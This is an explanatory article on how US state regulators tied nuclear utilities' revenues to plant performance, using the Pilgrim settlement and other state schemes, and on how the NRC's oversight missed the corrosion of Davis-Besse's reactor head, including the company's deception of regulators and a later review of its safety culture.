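Reactors are expensive to build but cheap to fuel. When one shuts down, the utility must burn more coal, oil or gas elsewhere or buy power from a neighbouring utility, which usually costs far more than running the reactor. State rules generally let a utility pass its fuel costs on to customers, so customers could pay for an outage even if the utility's poor maintenance had caused it.

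A state could refuse to let a utility recover costs it had incurred imprudently. It reviewed outages afterward in adversarial hearings about whether managers had acted reasonably, and nobody could predict the result. *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators* (Martin, Baker and Olson, 1991), a survey for the NRC, found that utilities and state regulators both saw an advantage in setting the rewards and penalties in advance. A formula also split the cost of outages between investors and customers and gave the utility a reason to avoid them.

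The usual measure was the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produced as a share of what it would have produced at full power all year. Eleven states had incentive plans for nuclear plants in effect in 1984, according to the NRC memo *Incentive Regulation of Generation Facilities by State PUCs* (Saltzman, 1984). By February 1991, Martin and colleagues counted 21 programmes covering 60 reactors in 16 states. Eleven of these programmes used a formula based on nuclear performance to set the amount of money. Most of the others gave regulators a target to consult and let them decide the amount.

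### The Pilgrim settlement

Pilgrim was a single reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts, owned by Boston Edison. It shut down in April 1986 and stayed shut for 33 months. In October 1987, Governor Michael Dukakis and Attorney General James Shannon petitioned the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke the plant's licence. They wanted a full hearing on its safety problems before it restarted.

The plant was running again by 1989, but three disputes about money remained. Boston Edison wanted to raise its rates by 8.4%, or $86 million a year. It also faced a petition to stop it charging customers for its investment in Pilgrim, and a case over $250 million of replacement fuel. A settlement in November 1989 resolved all three. The company dropped the rate increase, wrote off $101 million it had spent on the plant during the outage, and agreed not to file for another increase until 1992. The state energy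 office, the attorney general's office and the advocacy group Massachusetts Public Interest Research Group (MASSPIRG) took part in the negotiations, as The Christian Science Monitor's *More Ratepayers Get a Break* reported at the time.

In return, the company's revenue would rise by $20 million in 1990 and by somewhat more in each of the next two years. A formula would adjust these increases up or down. Unlike most state schemes, it included measures of safety as well as output.

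| Measure | No reward or penalty | Maximum reward | Maximum penalty | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | 60% to 76% | $15 million | $30 million | 77% |
| Average NRC assessment score | 1.6 to 1.8 | $3 million | $6 million | 15% |
| Five performance indicators | Near the industry average or median | $1.5 million | $3 million | 8% |
| Total | | $19.5 million | $39 million | 100% |

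For output, Boston Edison gained $1 million for each percentage point of capacity factor above 76% and lost $1 million for each point below 60%. Capacity factors from 60% to 76% fell in a dead band, a range with no reward or penalty.

The second measure came from the NRC's Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Every year or so, a board of NRC officials reviewed a plant and scored it from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) in several areas, such as operations and maintenance. The Massachusetts formula averaged these scores. Each tenth of a point below 1.6 earned $500,000, so a perfect 1.0 earned $3 million. Each tenth above 1.8 cost $500,000, so a 3.0 cost $6 million.

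The five indicators were automatic reactor shutdowns, safety system failures, times when safety systems had to start, the workers' total radiation dose, and the maintenance backlog. Each could earn up to $300,000 or cost up to $600,000. For most of them, the formula compared Pilgrim with an industry average.

### What a day offline cost

One percentage point of annual capacity factor equals 3.65 days at full power. At $1 million a point, each lost day cost Boston Edison about $274,000 if the plant was outside the dead band and nothing if it was inside.

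Suppose engineers want to stop the reactor for ten days to repair a valve. The shutdown would lower the plant's capacity factor for the year by 2.74 percentage points. How much money the owner would lose under the formula depends on what the capacity factor would otherwise have been.

| Capacity factor without the repair | With the repair | Cost of the repair under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 55.3% | $2.74 million |
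| 62% | 59.3% | $0.74 million |
| 70% | 67.3% | $0 |
| 78% | 75.3% | $2 million |
| 85% | 82.3% | $2.74 million |

At 70%, the formula leaves the managers free to decide on engineering grounds alone. The dead band is 16 points wide, so a plant that begins at its upper edge can lose 58 days before any penalty starts. At 85%, the repair costs $2.74 million, and the formula's safety terms offer little to offset this. Boston Edison would need to improve its average SALP score by more than half a point to recover the money, and the NRC might not finish its next review for a year. Avoiding the largest possible penalty on an indicator is worth $600,000, or 2.2 days of output.

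Output thus accounted for about 77% of both the maximum reward and the maximum penalty, but it could have much less effect in any one year. For the first year, which ended in October 1990, the projected capacity factor was 71%, well inside the dead band. The latest average SALP score, 1.7, was also inside its band. By August 1990 the five indicators had earned the company $200,000, all for a low radiation dose. If the plant had repeated its average capacity factor from before the long outage, 56.8%, the company would have lost $3.2 million under the formula.

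Pilgrim still faced some financial pressure within the dead band. An older Massachusetts programme set the plant an availability goal of 71.9% that year, and the state could review the company's fuel costs if the plant fell short. An accurate account of a manager's incentives would have to include this programme, the company's other contracts and any bonuses it paid its staff.

### The NRC's objections

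When a congressman asked about incentive schemes in March 1990, the commission's chairman, Kenneth Carr, answered that they should give safety the same weight as production. He also said that states should not base them on SALP scores or the NRC's other performance indicators (NRC, 1990).

A state that wants to pay for safety needs some way to measure it, and it was hard to avoid the NRC's measures because they were the most obvious ones. Pilgrim's formula already tied less than a quarter of the money to safety, and removing the measures the NRC disliked would have tied all of it to output. Martin and colleagues also note that a state scheme focused on safety might interfere with the NRC's exclusive federal authority over nuclear safety, so a state was on firmer legal ground if it paid only for electricity.

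The objections to using SALP were still good. The NRC had designed the reviews to help it decide where to send its inspectors and to tell managers what was wrong. The scores summarised a board's judgement, and the areas reviewed could vary from plant to plant. With seven areas, a typical number at the time, a single area marked 3 instead of 2 would raise the average by 0.14, which was worth roughly $700,000 outside the dead band. That would give managers a reason to argue about the mark, or to look for a quick fix that might improve it, when the NRC wanted them to deal with the problem the board had found. A large penalty would also take money from a plant that might need it for repairs.

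The most serious concern was that some workers and managers would keep quiet about problems if a frank conversation with an NRC inspector could lower a score and cost the company $500,000. Inspectors relied on them to point out problems that a routine inspection might miss. Such silence would be an example of the second half of Campbell's law, in which pressure on a measure damages the process it was meant to monitor. The NRC cited no case of this at Pilgrim, and the scheme was only months old.

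MASSPIRG defended the measures. Its consultants had looked for ones that reflected Pilgrim's recurring problems, encouraged timely maintenance and gave early warning of trouble. The group said it understood the NRC's concerns and offered to help find better indicators. New York's utility commission had earlier proposed using SALP scores and NRC fines to decide rewards, with cash bonuses for the plant's workers, but it withdrew the plan.

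Another weakness of the five indicators was that they counted few events. The benchmark for automatic shutdowns was 1.85 a year. If shutdowns occur at random and a plant's true average is 1.85, it has about a 45% chance of having none or one in a given year and a 28% chance of three or more, so much of the difference between a good year and a bad one would be luck.

### Sharp thresholds and short periods

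The NRC's other two objections applied to payments for output. New Jersey's 1987 scheme had a sharp threshold, meaning that a small shortfall triggered a large penalty. Its target was 70%, with a dead band from 60% to 80%. A utility whose reactors averaged 60% paid nothing. At 59%, it paid a fifth of the cost of replacement fuel for all eleven points below the target, not just the one point below 60%. When the average was just above 60% near the end of the year, a few days of shutdown could cost a company millions of dollars.

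New Jersey corrected this in 1990 by narrowing the dead band to 65–75% and counting penalties from the band's edge, so a utility at 64% paid for only one percentage point. Pilgrim's formula was graduated this way from the start.

Pilgrim did have a short measuring period, however. Suppose the plant is heading for 85% in October, the last month of the period, when engineers find a valve that needs a ten-day repair. They think the valve will probably hold for several weeks. The managers expect 68% the following year, which includes a long refuelling outage. Stopping for the repair at once would cost $2.74 million under the formula. Waiting until November would move it into a year when the formula charges nothing, so the managers have a $2.74 million incentive to run for a few more weeks with a faulty valve.

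A longer period makes this opportunity rarer and smooths out ordinary variation. Hatch 1, a reactor in Georgia, had annual capacity factors between 54% and 98% from 1985 to 1989. Its three-year averages over the same span ranged only from 64% to 79%.

### Arkansas and Georgia

Arkansas built its scheme around individual outages. From 1980 the state refused to let Arkansas Power and Light recover any of the extra fuel cost for each 30 consecutive days that a reactor was down for reasons other than refuelling. It softened the rule in 1983. From then on, if a reactor fell below its target of around 72%, the company had to bear all of the extra fuel cost for the first 30 days of outage in a 12-month period and 10% for later days. Penalties came to about $130 million from 1980 to 1987. The company earned its first reward, of $427,000, in 1988.

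Under the revised rule, each of the first 30 days of a shutdown cost ten times as much as each later day. This put the most pressure on short shutdowns, including those a careful operator takes to fix something before it breaks. Once a reactor had been down for a month, the company had less financial reason to hurry. Arkansas Power and Light told Martin and colleagues that it had weighed its operating decisions carefully so that the money would not obscure safety. That suggests managers felt the pressure, but it is weak evidence because any utility would say the same.

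Georgia's scheme, which began in January 1990, combined the output of four reactors over three years and compared it with the average for similar American reactors. The company and its customers would share savings and extra costs equally, and the maximum penalty could not exceed the maximum reward. If the four reactors were the same size, a ten-day shutdown of one would lower the combined figure by 0.23 points, compared with 2.74 points at Pilgrim. The Philadelphia utility PECO (1990) also noted in its comments to the NRC that pooling several reactors can steady a figure even over a single year.

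Averaging makes one repair much less likely to push a company out of the dead band, and managers could benefit from postponing a repair past a deadline only once every three years. But it doesn't make an outage cheaper once the company is outside the dead band. In Georgia, the company would still pay for half of the extra fuel for each lost day, however many years the average covered.

### The draft policy and the final one

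The NRC published its draft policy statement in October 1990. All the commissioners approved its publication, though Carr thought the statement unnecessary (Chilk, 1990, *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities*). In the draft, the NRC warned against sharp thresholds, short measuring periods, and rewards based on SALP scores or performance indicators, which it argued might push a utility to hurry work or put off a shutdown for maintenance. It also accepted that a good scheme could help safety by rewarding a company for fixing the recurring faults that cause unplanned shutdowns.

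The NRC received 37 comments, including 14 from state commissions and 12 from utilities or their lawyers. In May 1991 its staff submitted a final version, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991), for approval. It kept the warnings and added more advice on what to do instead.

- States should consider a "reasonably broad" dead band.
- They could use a rolling average over three or four years, with allowance for refuelling and bad weather.
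- They might set targets from the industry's average, offer equal opportunities for reward and penalty, let a company save credit from a good year to offset a bad one, and measure a company's whole system instead of a single reactor.

Some commenters had asked for more precision, for example on where a short period ends and a long one begins. The staff declined because states and utilities knew more about designing such schemes than the NRC did. The policy was advisory, but the NRC did ask utilities to report new schemes and any rewards or penalties they received.

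Pilgrim's formula met only some of these standards. It had a broad dead band and no sharp thresholds, but it measured one reactor over one year, its penalties were twice as large as its rewards, and it used both SALP scores and performance indicators. The changes in the final version also fit the multitask model, which recommends weak rewards for output when competing work is hard to measure. A broad dead band removes the reward over the range where a plant usually operates.

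### How much the money mattered

The NRC had looked at the wider question after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. According to the NRC's *Task IV.F*, staff were to ask whether a utility's finances affected safety, whether monitoring them would show when a company was tempted to cut corners, and whether better communication with economic regulators would help. The agency also increased its inspections of the tests done as a new reactor builds up to full power, since a company in a hurry to sell electricity might take shortcuts. In 1981 the staff concluded that financial disincentives to safety existed but had a small effect, because licence conditions limited what a utility could do and any savings from taking risks were small next to the cost of losing a plant and cleaning up an accident. The NRC closed the item.

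The second of those reasons is weaker than it looks, because putting off a repair creates only a chance of an accident. Suppose an accident would cost the company $2 billion. Putting off the ten-day repair saves $2.74 million, so it makes financial sense unless it raises the chance of an accident by more than 1 in 730. That would be an enormous increase by nuclear standards, since the NRC's benchmark for serious core damage was about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The cost of an accident would deter a company from extreme recklessness, but not from many smaller risks that a regulator would reject. Licence conditions and inspectors were meant to limit those.

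In 1990 and 1991 the NRC again described the effect of incentive schemes on safety as small, though Martin and colleagues note that it had not analysed the effect in detail. Utilities said much the same, and those in New Jersey testified that the formulas had caused no measurable harm to safe operation, but these companies had an obvious reason to say so. NRC staff did identify six state programmes that could seriously affect a utility's finances, and three more with features that concerned them.

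The maximum penalty of $39 million was under 4% of Boston Edison's annual revenue, which was about $1 billion, judging by its request for an increase of 8.4%, or $86 million. The penalty would have been a much larger share of the company's profit, or of the budget for running the plant.

California's figures provide slight evidence that thresholds mattered. Its main scheme imposed penalties below 55%, measured over a fuel cycle of about 18 months. Of the 12 completed cycles that Martin and colleagues list for Southern California Edison, three finished between 55.1% and 55.5%. Managers trying to avoid a penalty would produce results like these, but with so few cycles, chance could too. Another company operated one of the three reactors, and one further cycle ended just below the threshold, at 54.6%. Southern California Edison said that it did not run its plants to meet the target.

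The best counterevidence comes from Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast. From July 1988 its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, earned revenue from the plant only for the electricity it produced, with no dead band, which was a far stronger incentive than Pilgrim's. The company reported that it then raised the plant's operating and maintenance budgets by 20% to 25% and gave preventive maintenance and spare parts a high priority. Both reactors' capacity factors rose from less than 70% in the first fuel cycle to above 80% in the third.

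The arrangement was to last 28 years, and the company bore the cost of equipment failures and long outages throughout. Neglected maintenance would eventually reduce its revenue, so paying for output also gave it a reason to maintain the plant, an exception that the multitask model allows for. Such a contract gives less reason to maintain a safety system that stands idle until an emergency, since a plant can produce electricity for decades with a faulty one. The settlement also set up an independent committee to monitor the plant's safety. Most of the evidence for the settlement's success came from the company and covered little more than two years.

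Industry bodies saw risks in these incentive schemes. The Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC, 1990), which represented every nuclear utility, wanted the NRC to abolish numerical SALP scores because states and financial analysts were misusing them. It also asked for graduated formulas with a dead band. The Edison Electric Institute (1990), the association of investor-owned utilities, objected to basing any payment on automatic shutdowns or safety system starts. Several utilities wanted the NRC to discourage all incentive schemes unless someone could show that they improved safety. These objections were reasonable, but utilities also had a financial interest in avoiding penalties. State regulators had the opposite interest, and their association, NARUC (1990), saw no necessary conflict between economic efficiency and safe operation.

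### What became of the schemes

Some schemes ended before the NRC finished its policy. Arizona dropped its scheme for the Palo Verde plant in 1989, and the Diablo Canyon settlement replaced an earlier scheme that had paid $14 million for a year at 88% with no refuelling outage. Pilgrim's performance adjustment lasted longer in some form, and the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities was still dealing with a "New Performance Adjustment Charge" for Boston Edison in 1995.

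The NRC suspended SALP in 1998 and later replaced it with a different oversight system. Boston Edison sold Pilgrim in 1999 as part of the state's deregulation of electricity, and left the generating business with that sale, according to FindLaw's *Department Approves Divestiture of Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station*. A plant that sells its power on the open market earns nothing for any hour it is shut, with no dead band in which lost output leaves its revenue unchanged.

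## Davis-Besse: good ratings and a corroding reactor

The system that replaced SALP took effect in April 2000. For almost two years the NRC gave the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio its best rating in every category, while acid ate a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. When workers discovered the hole in March 2002, only a thin steel lining was holding back the cooling water. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains how the NRC missed the hole. GAO did not examine the owner's conduct, which federal investigators were already looking into, so the account of that conduct here comes mostly from the company's own investigation.

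### How the acid got through

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), part of the utility FirstEnergy, runs Davis-Besse, a pressurised-water reactor on Lake Erie. The water that cools the fuel contains dilute boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. A steel vessel holds the fuel and the water. Its bolted lid, the vessel head, was 18 feet across and 6 inches thick, and 69 vertical tubes called nozzles passed through it to hold the control rods.

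Nozzles can crack with age. Water that escapes through a crack usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals of boric acid, which do not corrode steel. If the water stays liquid, the acid can become concentrated enough to dissolve carbon steel. An industry study had put the rate at up to 4 inches a year, fast enough to go through a head 6 inches thick in 18 months.

The acid stopped at the vessel's stainless-steel lining, which resists it. Published figures for the lining's thickness range from 3/16 inch (GAO) to 3/8 inch (an NRC account). The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, water would have poured out of the vessel, and if the emergency systems had then failed, the fuel would probably have melted. The NRC estimated in 2004 that the head would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

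The plant shut down on 16 February 2002 to refuel and to inspect the nozzles. By 27 February FirstEnergy had reported cracks in three nozzles near the centre of the head, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*. Workers repairing one of the nozzles found it was loose, cleared away the deposits around it and saw the cavity. Nobody had been looking for missing steel, and a US Energy Department summary, *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, calls this a chance discovery. It was only partly chance, because the NRC had asked for the inspection that revealed the cracks.

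### Colours and the action matrix

The NRC wanted its new Reactor Oversight Process to be more objective and predictable than SALP's scores. GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) describes the two kinds of evidence the process uses.

Performance indicators are figures that the companies report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns or the reliability of the sirens that warn nearby residents. Inspection findings are failures that NRC inspectors discover at the plant. The NRC gives each indicator and finding a colour. Green means very little effect on safety, and white, yellow and red mark increasing levels of risk. A finding that affects the chance of damage to the reactor core turns from green to white when the added risk passes 1 in a million a year, to yellow at 1 in 100,000 and to red at 1 in 10,000.

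The colours determine where a plant stands in a table called the action matrix, which sets how closely the NRC watches it. In simplified form, it had these categories:

| Category | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green | Routine inspections only |
| 2 | One or two whites | Inspects the problem and the repair |
| 3 | Several whites in one area of safety, or a yellow | Carries out a broader extra inspection |
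| 4 | A red, several yellows, or problems that persist | Applies the closest oversight of a plant that may still run |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Keeps the plant shut |

This corrects one weakness of the average SALP score that Massachusetts used at Pilgrim, because a plant can't offset a red finding in maintenance with good marks elsewhere.

### Why every rating stayed green

The NRC limited leakage from unidentified sources in the cooling system to 1 gallon a minute. Until mid-1998 Davis-Besse leaked about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty relief valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, the rate stayed between 0.15 and 0.25, several times the old level but well within the limit.

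The NRC also banned any leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the vessel head. A plant that found such a leak had to shut down within 36 hours. But as long as nobody knew where the water came from, nobody could say the plant was breaking the ban, so the plant could expect more trouble from finding the leak than from continuing to operate with it.

The new system's indicator for coolant leaks was little help, because it counted leakage whose source the plant had already identified. An indicator for unidentified leaks would probably have been green too, because the existing one turned white at half the permitted amount and Davis-Besse's unidentified leakage was at most a quarter of its limit.

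There were other symptoms that no indicator covered. The coolers that circulate air around the reactor had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but workers cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The radiation monitors' filters, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust.

NRC inspectors knew about the leak, the acid and the rust. They mentioned all three in their 1999 reports, and described the rust and clogged filters as a "distraction to plant personnel". From 2000 the new system restricted inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. Since the leak was within limits, inspectors stopped discussing it in their reports. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the two resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head in spring 2000. The inspector didn't remember them, but told GAO that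 he wouldn't have thought them significant at the time.

Good ratings also justified fewer inspections, which made problems less likely to be found and an all-green record easier to keep. The NRC's regional office was busy with troubled plants and gave less attention to those it considered good performers. The post of senior engineer responsible for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of the year to June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000, which included the refuelling shutdown when the photographs were taken.

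The NRC's colour ratings reflected the corrosion only after someone had found the hole in the reactor head. The agency issued a red finding for the corroded head in 2003, a year after the discovery.

### How the plant got used to boric acid

FirstEnergy asked a team of employees and consultants, led by an engineer from one of its other plants, to find out why nobody had recognised the danger. The team interviewed more than 120 people and presented its conclusions in August 2002 in FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002). NRC officials questioned the team the same day, as transcribed in the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting* (2002).

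Part of the problem was that workers could inspect and clean the reactor head only through 18 openings, each 5 by 7 inches, in a structure above it. For more than a decade, FirstEnergy and the plant's earlier management put off a modification that would have improved access, mainly because of its cost. Staff reported boric acid on the head in 1996, but the plant downgraded the report and closed it after two years and nine months. Staff again left some deposits in place in 1998.

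In 2000, workers found acid that had flowed out through the openings like lava. They spent about 280 hours trying to clean the head, then stopped when it had to go back on the reactor. Those involved also thought they could do no better with the equipment they had. Nobody assessed whether it was safe to run with the remaining acid in place, and the plant recorded the head as clean.

The plant dealt with the other symptoms in much the same way. It bought equipment to clean the air coolers faster. Engineers attributed the rust to residue from equipment tests, or to corroding ducts and pipes, and installed extra air filters to remove it. A laboratory reported in November 1999 that the rust particles probably came from a steam leak.

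The team's main finding was that managers had focused on production and taken "minimum actions to meet regulatory requirements". Its leader, Steve Loehlein, told the NRC that the focus on production was no problem by itself, since any power company wants to produce power, but that it became harmful when combined with a belief that compliance equals safety. He thought managers would have dealt with the head if somebody had called it a compliance issue.

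It was in fact a compliance issue, because the plant's own procedure required workers to remove boric acid and find its source. When Jack Grobe, who chaired the NRC's oversight panel for the plant, pointed this out, Loehlein agreed that following the procedure as written would have been enough.

Staff also treated problems as minor until someone proved them serious, which distorted one of the plant's own indicators. The indicator tracked how well the plant handled its most serious problem reports. It excluded reports that staff had rated too low, so the plant could appear good at fixing serious problems because it classified few as serious. The team did not say that anyone did this on purpose.

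Much of this looks like the normalisation of deviance. In the early 1990s, senior managers had insisted that workers clean any acid off the head at once, but by the end of the decade the plant was restarting with acid still on the head. Like the engineers who studied the shuttle's O-rings, staff had an explanation for each symptom, but they did far less analysis to support it. They also believed that older plants would suffer cracked nozzles first. The NRC called this "complete denial", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

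Managers repeatedly deferred the modification even though they knew what it was for, so the deferrals are better evidence than the misread rust that cost came ahead of safety. The misreading is more likely to have been an honest mistake. Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported from a leaked document that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, took a harsher view and warned other utilities that putting production first could be a wider problem.

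### Bonuses and radiation doses

The team also found that in the mid-1990s safety had carried a similar weight in bonuses at every level of management. FirstEnergy took over the plant's previous owner in 1997. By the end of the decade, top managers' bonuses depended more on production, while most of the bonus for lower-level staff still depended on safety. According to the FENOC slides, the scheme "rewards production more than safety at senior levels".

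The team listed this as an observation, not a cause, because it found no link between the bonuses and people's decisions. Lew Myers, the company's chief operating officer, said the scheme had never affected his decisions. His word is weak evidence because he was paid under the scheme, and the team's finding is also open to doubt because most of its members worked for the company. But the team dated the focus on production to the mid-1990s, before the bonuses changed, so the new scheme can't have started it, though it may have helped to keep it going. FirstEnergy promised to give safety more weight in the scheme anyway.

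The evidence that a safety target distorted the work is clearer for radiation dose. Staff had an incentive goal for keeping workers' total dose low during shutdowns. Pilgrim's pay formula had also rewarded a low dose. At Davis-Besse, the radiation-protection department controlled the dose by limiting how long people could spend on a job. When the time ran out, workers often left the job unfinished, and nobody asked senior managers for more time. A member of the team answered "Exactly" when Grobe suggested that dose had become a reason for not completing work.

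The dose target protected workers, as a low injury rate does. But it also rewarded the plant for keeping people away from equipment that needed attention, and cleaning the vessel head meant working close to the reactor. The team did not count the target as a root cause, because managers had allowed extra time and dose for cleaning the head in 2000.

### Seven more weeks

In early 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina discovered cracks running around its reactor nozzles. Such a crack can break a nozzle off and open a hole in the reactor. The NRC and the industry sorted the 69 American pressurised-water reactors by whether they had known cracks and how closely they resembled Oconee's reactors. They judged seven highly susceptible, including Davis-Besse. In August the NRC asked the owners of these seven to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why waiting was safe. The owners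 of five planned to meet the deadline.

FirstEnergy proposed to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 2001. The agency had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after it discovered control-room staff asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The two sides compromised on mid-February. FirstEnergy took some extra precautions in the meantime, according to NIRS (2002), an anti-nuclear campaign group.

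The NRC's internal investigator, the Inspector General, reported on 30 December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely because of what a shutdown would cost the company. The NRC (2003) reprinted the finding in its response. The Inspector General noted that weighing the cost fit one of the agency's performance goals, reducing unnecessary regulatory burden, but contrasted this with the safety purpose of the original December date. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply criticised the report, according to the engineering magazine ENR.

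The Inspector General also concluded that NRC staff had set themselves too high a burden of proof. The agency can act when it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant is safe, but staff had wanted absolute proof of a problem before they would shut a plant down. The August request had asked owners to show that waiting was safe, but by November NRC staff were trying to show that it was unsafe. They could only get that proof from an inspection, which required shutting the plant down.

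GAO took a similar view of the burden of proof and thought the decision lacked credibility. NRC staff had first judged that the plant failed several of the agency's safety principles, then let it keep running without recording what had changed. They did not explain their reasons until December 2002.

In a written reply to GAO's draft report in May 2004, the NRC (2004) said that its lawyers had not objected to the draft order and that weak legal grounds were not the reason for dropping it. It also stressed that it has to rely on owners for accurate information. Staff had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head at earlier shutdowns, and six similar plants with leaking nozzles had found only small amounts of dry, harmless crystals. The agency added that the delay did not cause the hole, which would have been there on 31 December anyway.

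FirstEnergy misled the regulator. In January 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and the Justice Department charged two former employees and a former contractor, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006). The NRC had already fined the company more than $5 million. The company's deception excuses much of the agency's decision but not all of it, because NRC inspectors had known about the clogged coolers and the rust for two years, and the people negotiating the date didn't know about them.

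GAO and the NRC also disagreed about the risk of waiting. NRC staff had estimated that cracked nozzles raised the chance of core damage by about 1 in 18,500 a year, and the agency's guidance normally ruled out increases above 1 in 100,000. GAO concluded that the risk was too high. The NRC answered that the plant would run for only about seven weeks, which reduced the added risk to about 1 in 200,000.

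The agency had a point, since running a risk for seven weeks is less dangerous than running it for a year. But staff had borrowed the guidance from a procedure for approving changes to a plant's licence. Used this way, it would even allow a plant to run at 50 times the yearly risk limit, provided it stopped after a week.

Both figures were far too low because they left out corrosion. A later NRC analysis put the chance of core damage during the plant's last year of operation at about 6 in 1,000, or about 100 times the yearly figure that staff had used. The analysis also counted some other faults discovered after the shutdown. The compromise mattered more than anybody knew at the time. FirstEnergy's original date would have kept the plant running for another six weeks, and the head might have lasted only two more months.

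### Rating a safety culture

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. The repairs and shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, and the company replaced the vessel head and the plant's senior managers. An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and the agency's senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC began requiring more thorough inspections of vessel heads and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid damage. GAO thought such severe corrosion was unlikely to happen again soon, but worried that the NRC still had no way to notice a different problem early.

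GAO wanted the NRC to assess safety culture, meaning the habits and attitudes that lead an organisation to give safety problems the attention they deserve. The NRC refused in its 2004 reply. It considered such judgements subjective and said that getting involved in a company's culture would amount to managing its plant.

At Davis-Besse, however, the NRC was already reviewing the company's attempts to rate its own safety culture. FirstEnergy had to satisfy the agency on this before it could restart the reactor, and the NRC (2004) examined the rating process in a special inspection. Managers from 21 departments met for two to four days at a time. They gave dozens of attributes a colour from green to red and combined the colours into overall ratings. The company revised the method ten times in less than a year.

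When inspectors asked FirstEnergy how it combined the colours, the company produced a system of simple averages. If green counted as 4 and red as 1, a group with 16 green attributes and one red would average 3.8, which rounds to green, even if the red rating meant that workers were afraid to report problems. The inspectors warned that averaging could hide a serious problem and lead to an unjustified restart, and the company replaced it with a discussion of each rating. The inspectors also objected to some of the criteria for yellow, which the company had defined as good enough for restart.

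The managers had a strong interest in a rating that would let the plant reopen. A survey of the workforce was more useful. In November 2003, workers in several important departments answered some questions more negatively than they had in March, and the NRC refused to close the issue until it understood why. The NRC allowed the restart in March 2004, on condition that outside assessors review the plant's safety culture every year for five years.

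By 2006 the NRC had changed its mind about other plants too and begun to add safety culture to the Reactor Oversight Process. It did this mainly by having inspectors record whether a finding reflected a wider weakness, such as careless work or a failure to fix known problems. If several findings at a plant had the same cause, the NRC could ask the company to assess its culture. Some in the industry objected that this would bring back the subjectivity that the process was meant to remove. The objection is reasonable, but Davis-Besse had a perfect record on the objective measures, and GAO found that plants with worse ratings tended to have these weaknesses.

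### Ratings that are nearly always green

GAO counted the results of the Reactor Oversight Process from 2001 to 2005.

| | Total | Worse than green |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection findings | More than 4,000 | 98 (86 white, 12 yellow or red) |
| Quarterly indicator reports | More than 30,000 | 156 |

About 97% of the findings and more than 99% of the indicator reports were green. Indicators that are almost always green can't rank ordinary plants, but the NRC never meant them to. It had set many of the thresholds to catch plants that were clearly worse than the rest of the industry.

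The system did distinguish between plants. Of the 103 reactors, 79 received extra oversight at some point in the five years, mostly for one or two white results, and 24 never did. If the 254 results worse than green had been spread at random, only about nine plants would have had none. This comparison overstates the differences between plants, because a single bad spell can keep an indicator white for several quarters. The five plants that reached category 4 are better evidence, since they generally stayed there a long time and their problems affected the whole organisation.

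The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a frequent critic of the NRC, found the same persistence over a longer period. Nearly a fifth of reactors had spent at least 40% of the system's first ten years under extra oversight. The group took this as proof that the system failed to make weak plants improve. It added that SALP had done no better, since the Dresden plant in Illinois was on a watch list for eight of SALP's last ten years. The ratings could apparently identify a weak plant, even if the NRC was slow to get it repaired.

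A white or yellow result is therefore informative, but how informative a green one is depends on the hazard. If a plant's pumps are failing, its indicators will probably change colour eventually, so a long run of green is some evidence that the pumps are sound. Davis-Besse's indicators would have been green with or without a hole in the vessel head, so its record was no evidence that the head was intact, and adding more indicators of the same kind would not have changed that.

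The system is now under review for a different reason. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. If the NRC does this by cutting routine inspections, plants with all-green ratings will lose the most scrutiny, because routine inspections are the only kind they get.

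## Peer ratings, insurance and deregulation in American nuclear power

The NRC's ratings of Davis-Besse were public, but American reactor operators had also been rating one another privately for more than twenty years through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse either, but it is probably the most admired example of an industry policing itself. Since it began work, American reactors have become more productive and, on most measures, safer.

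### Why one accident threatens every plant

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 wrecked one reactor but was expensive for every company that owned or was building one. The NRC paused licensing until February 1980 while its staff dealt with the emergency and reviewed the rules, as Benson recounts in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022). It then ordered changes at plants across the country. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had even wider effects. Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months, and Germany, thousands of miles from the tsunami, permanently closed eight of its own.

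American law also makes nuclear operators pay directly for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys private liability insurance up to a fixed amount. If an accident anywhere in the country causes more damage than that, every operator has to contribute, currently up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it owns.

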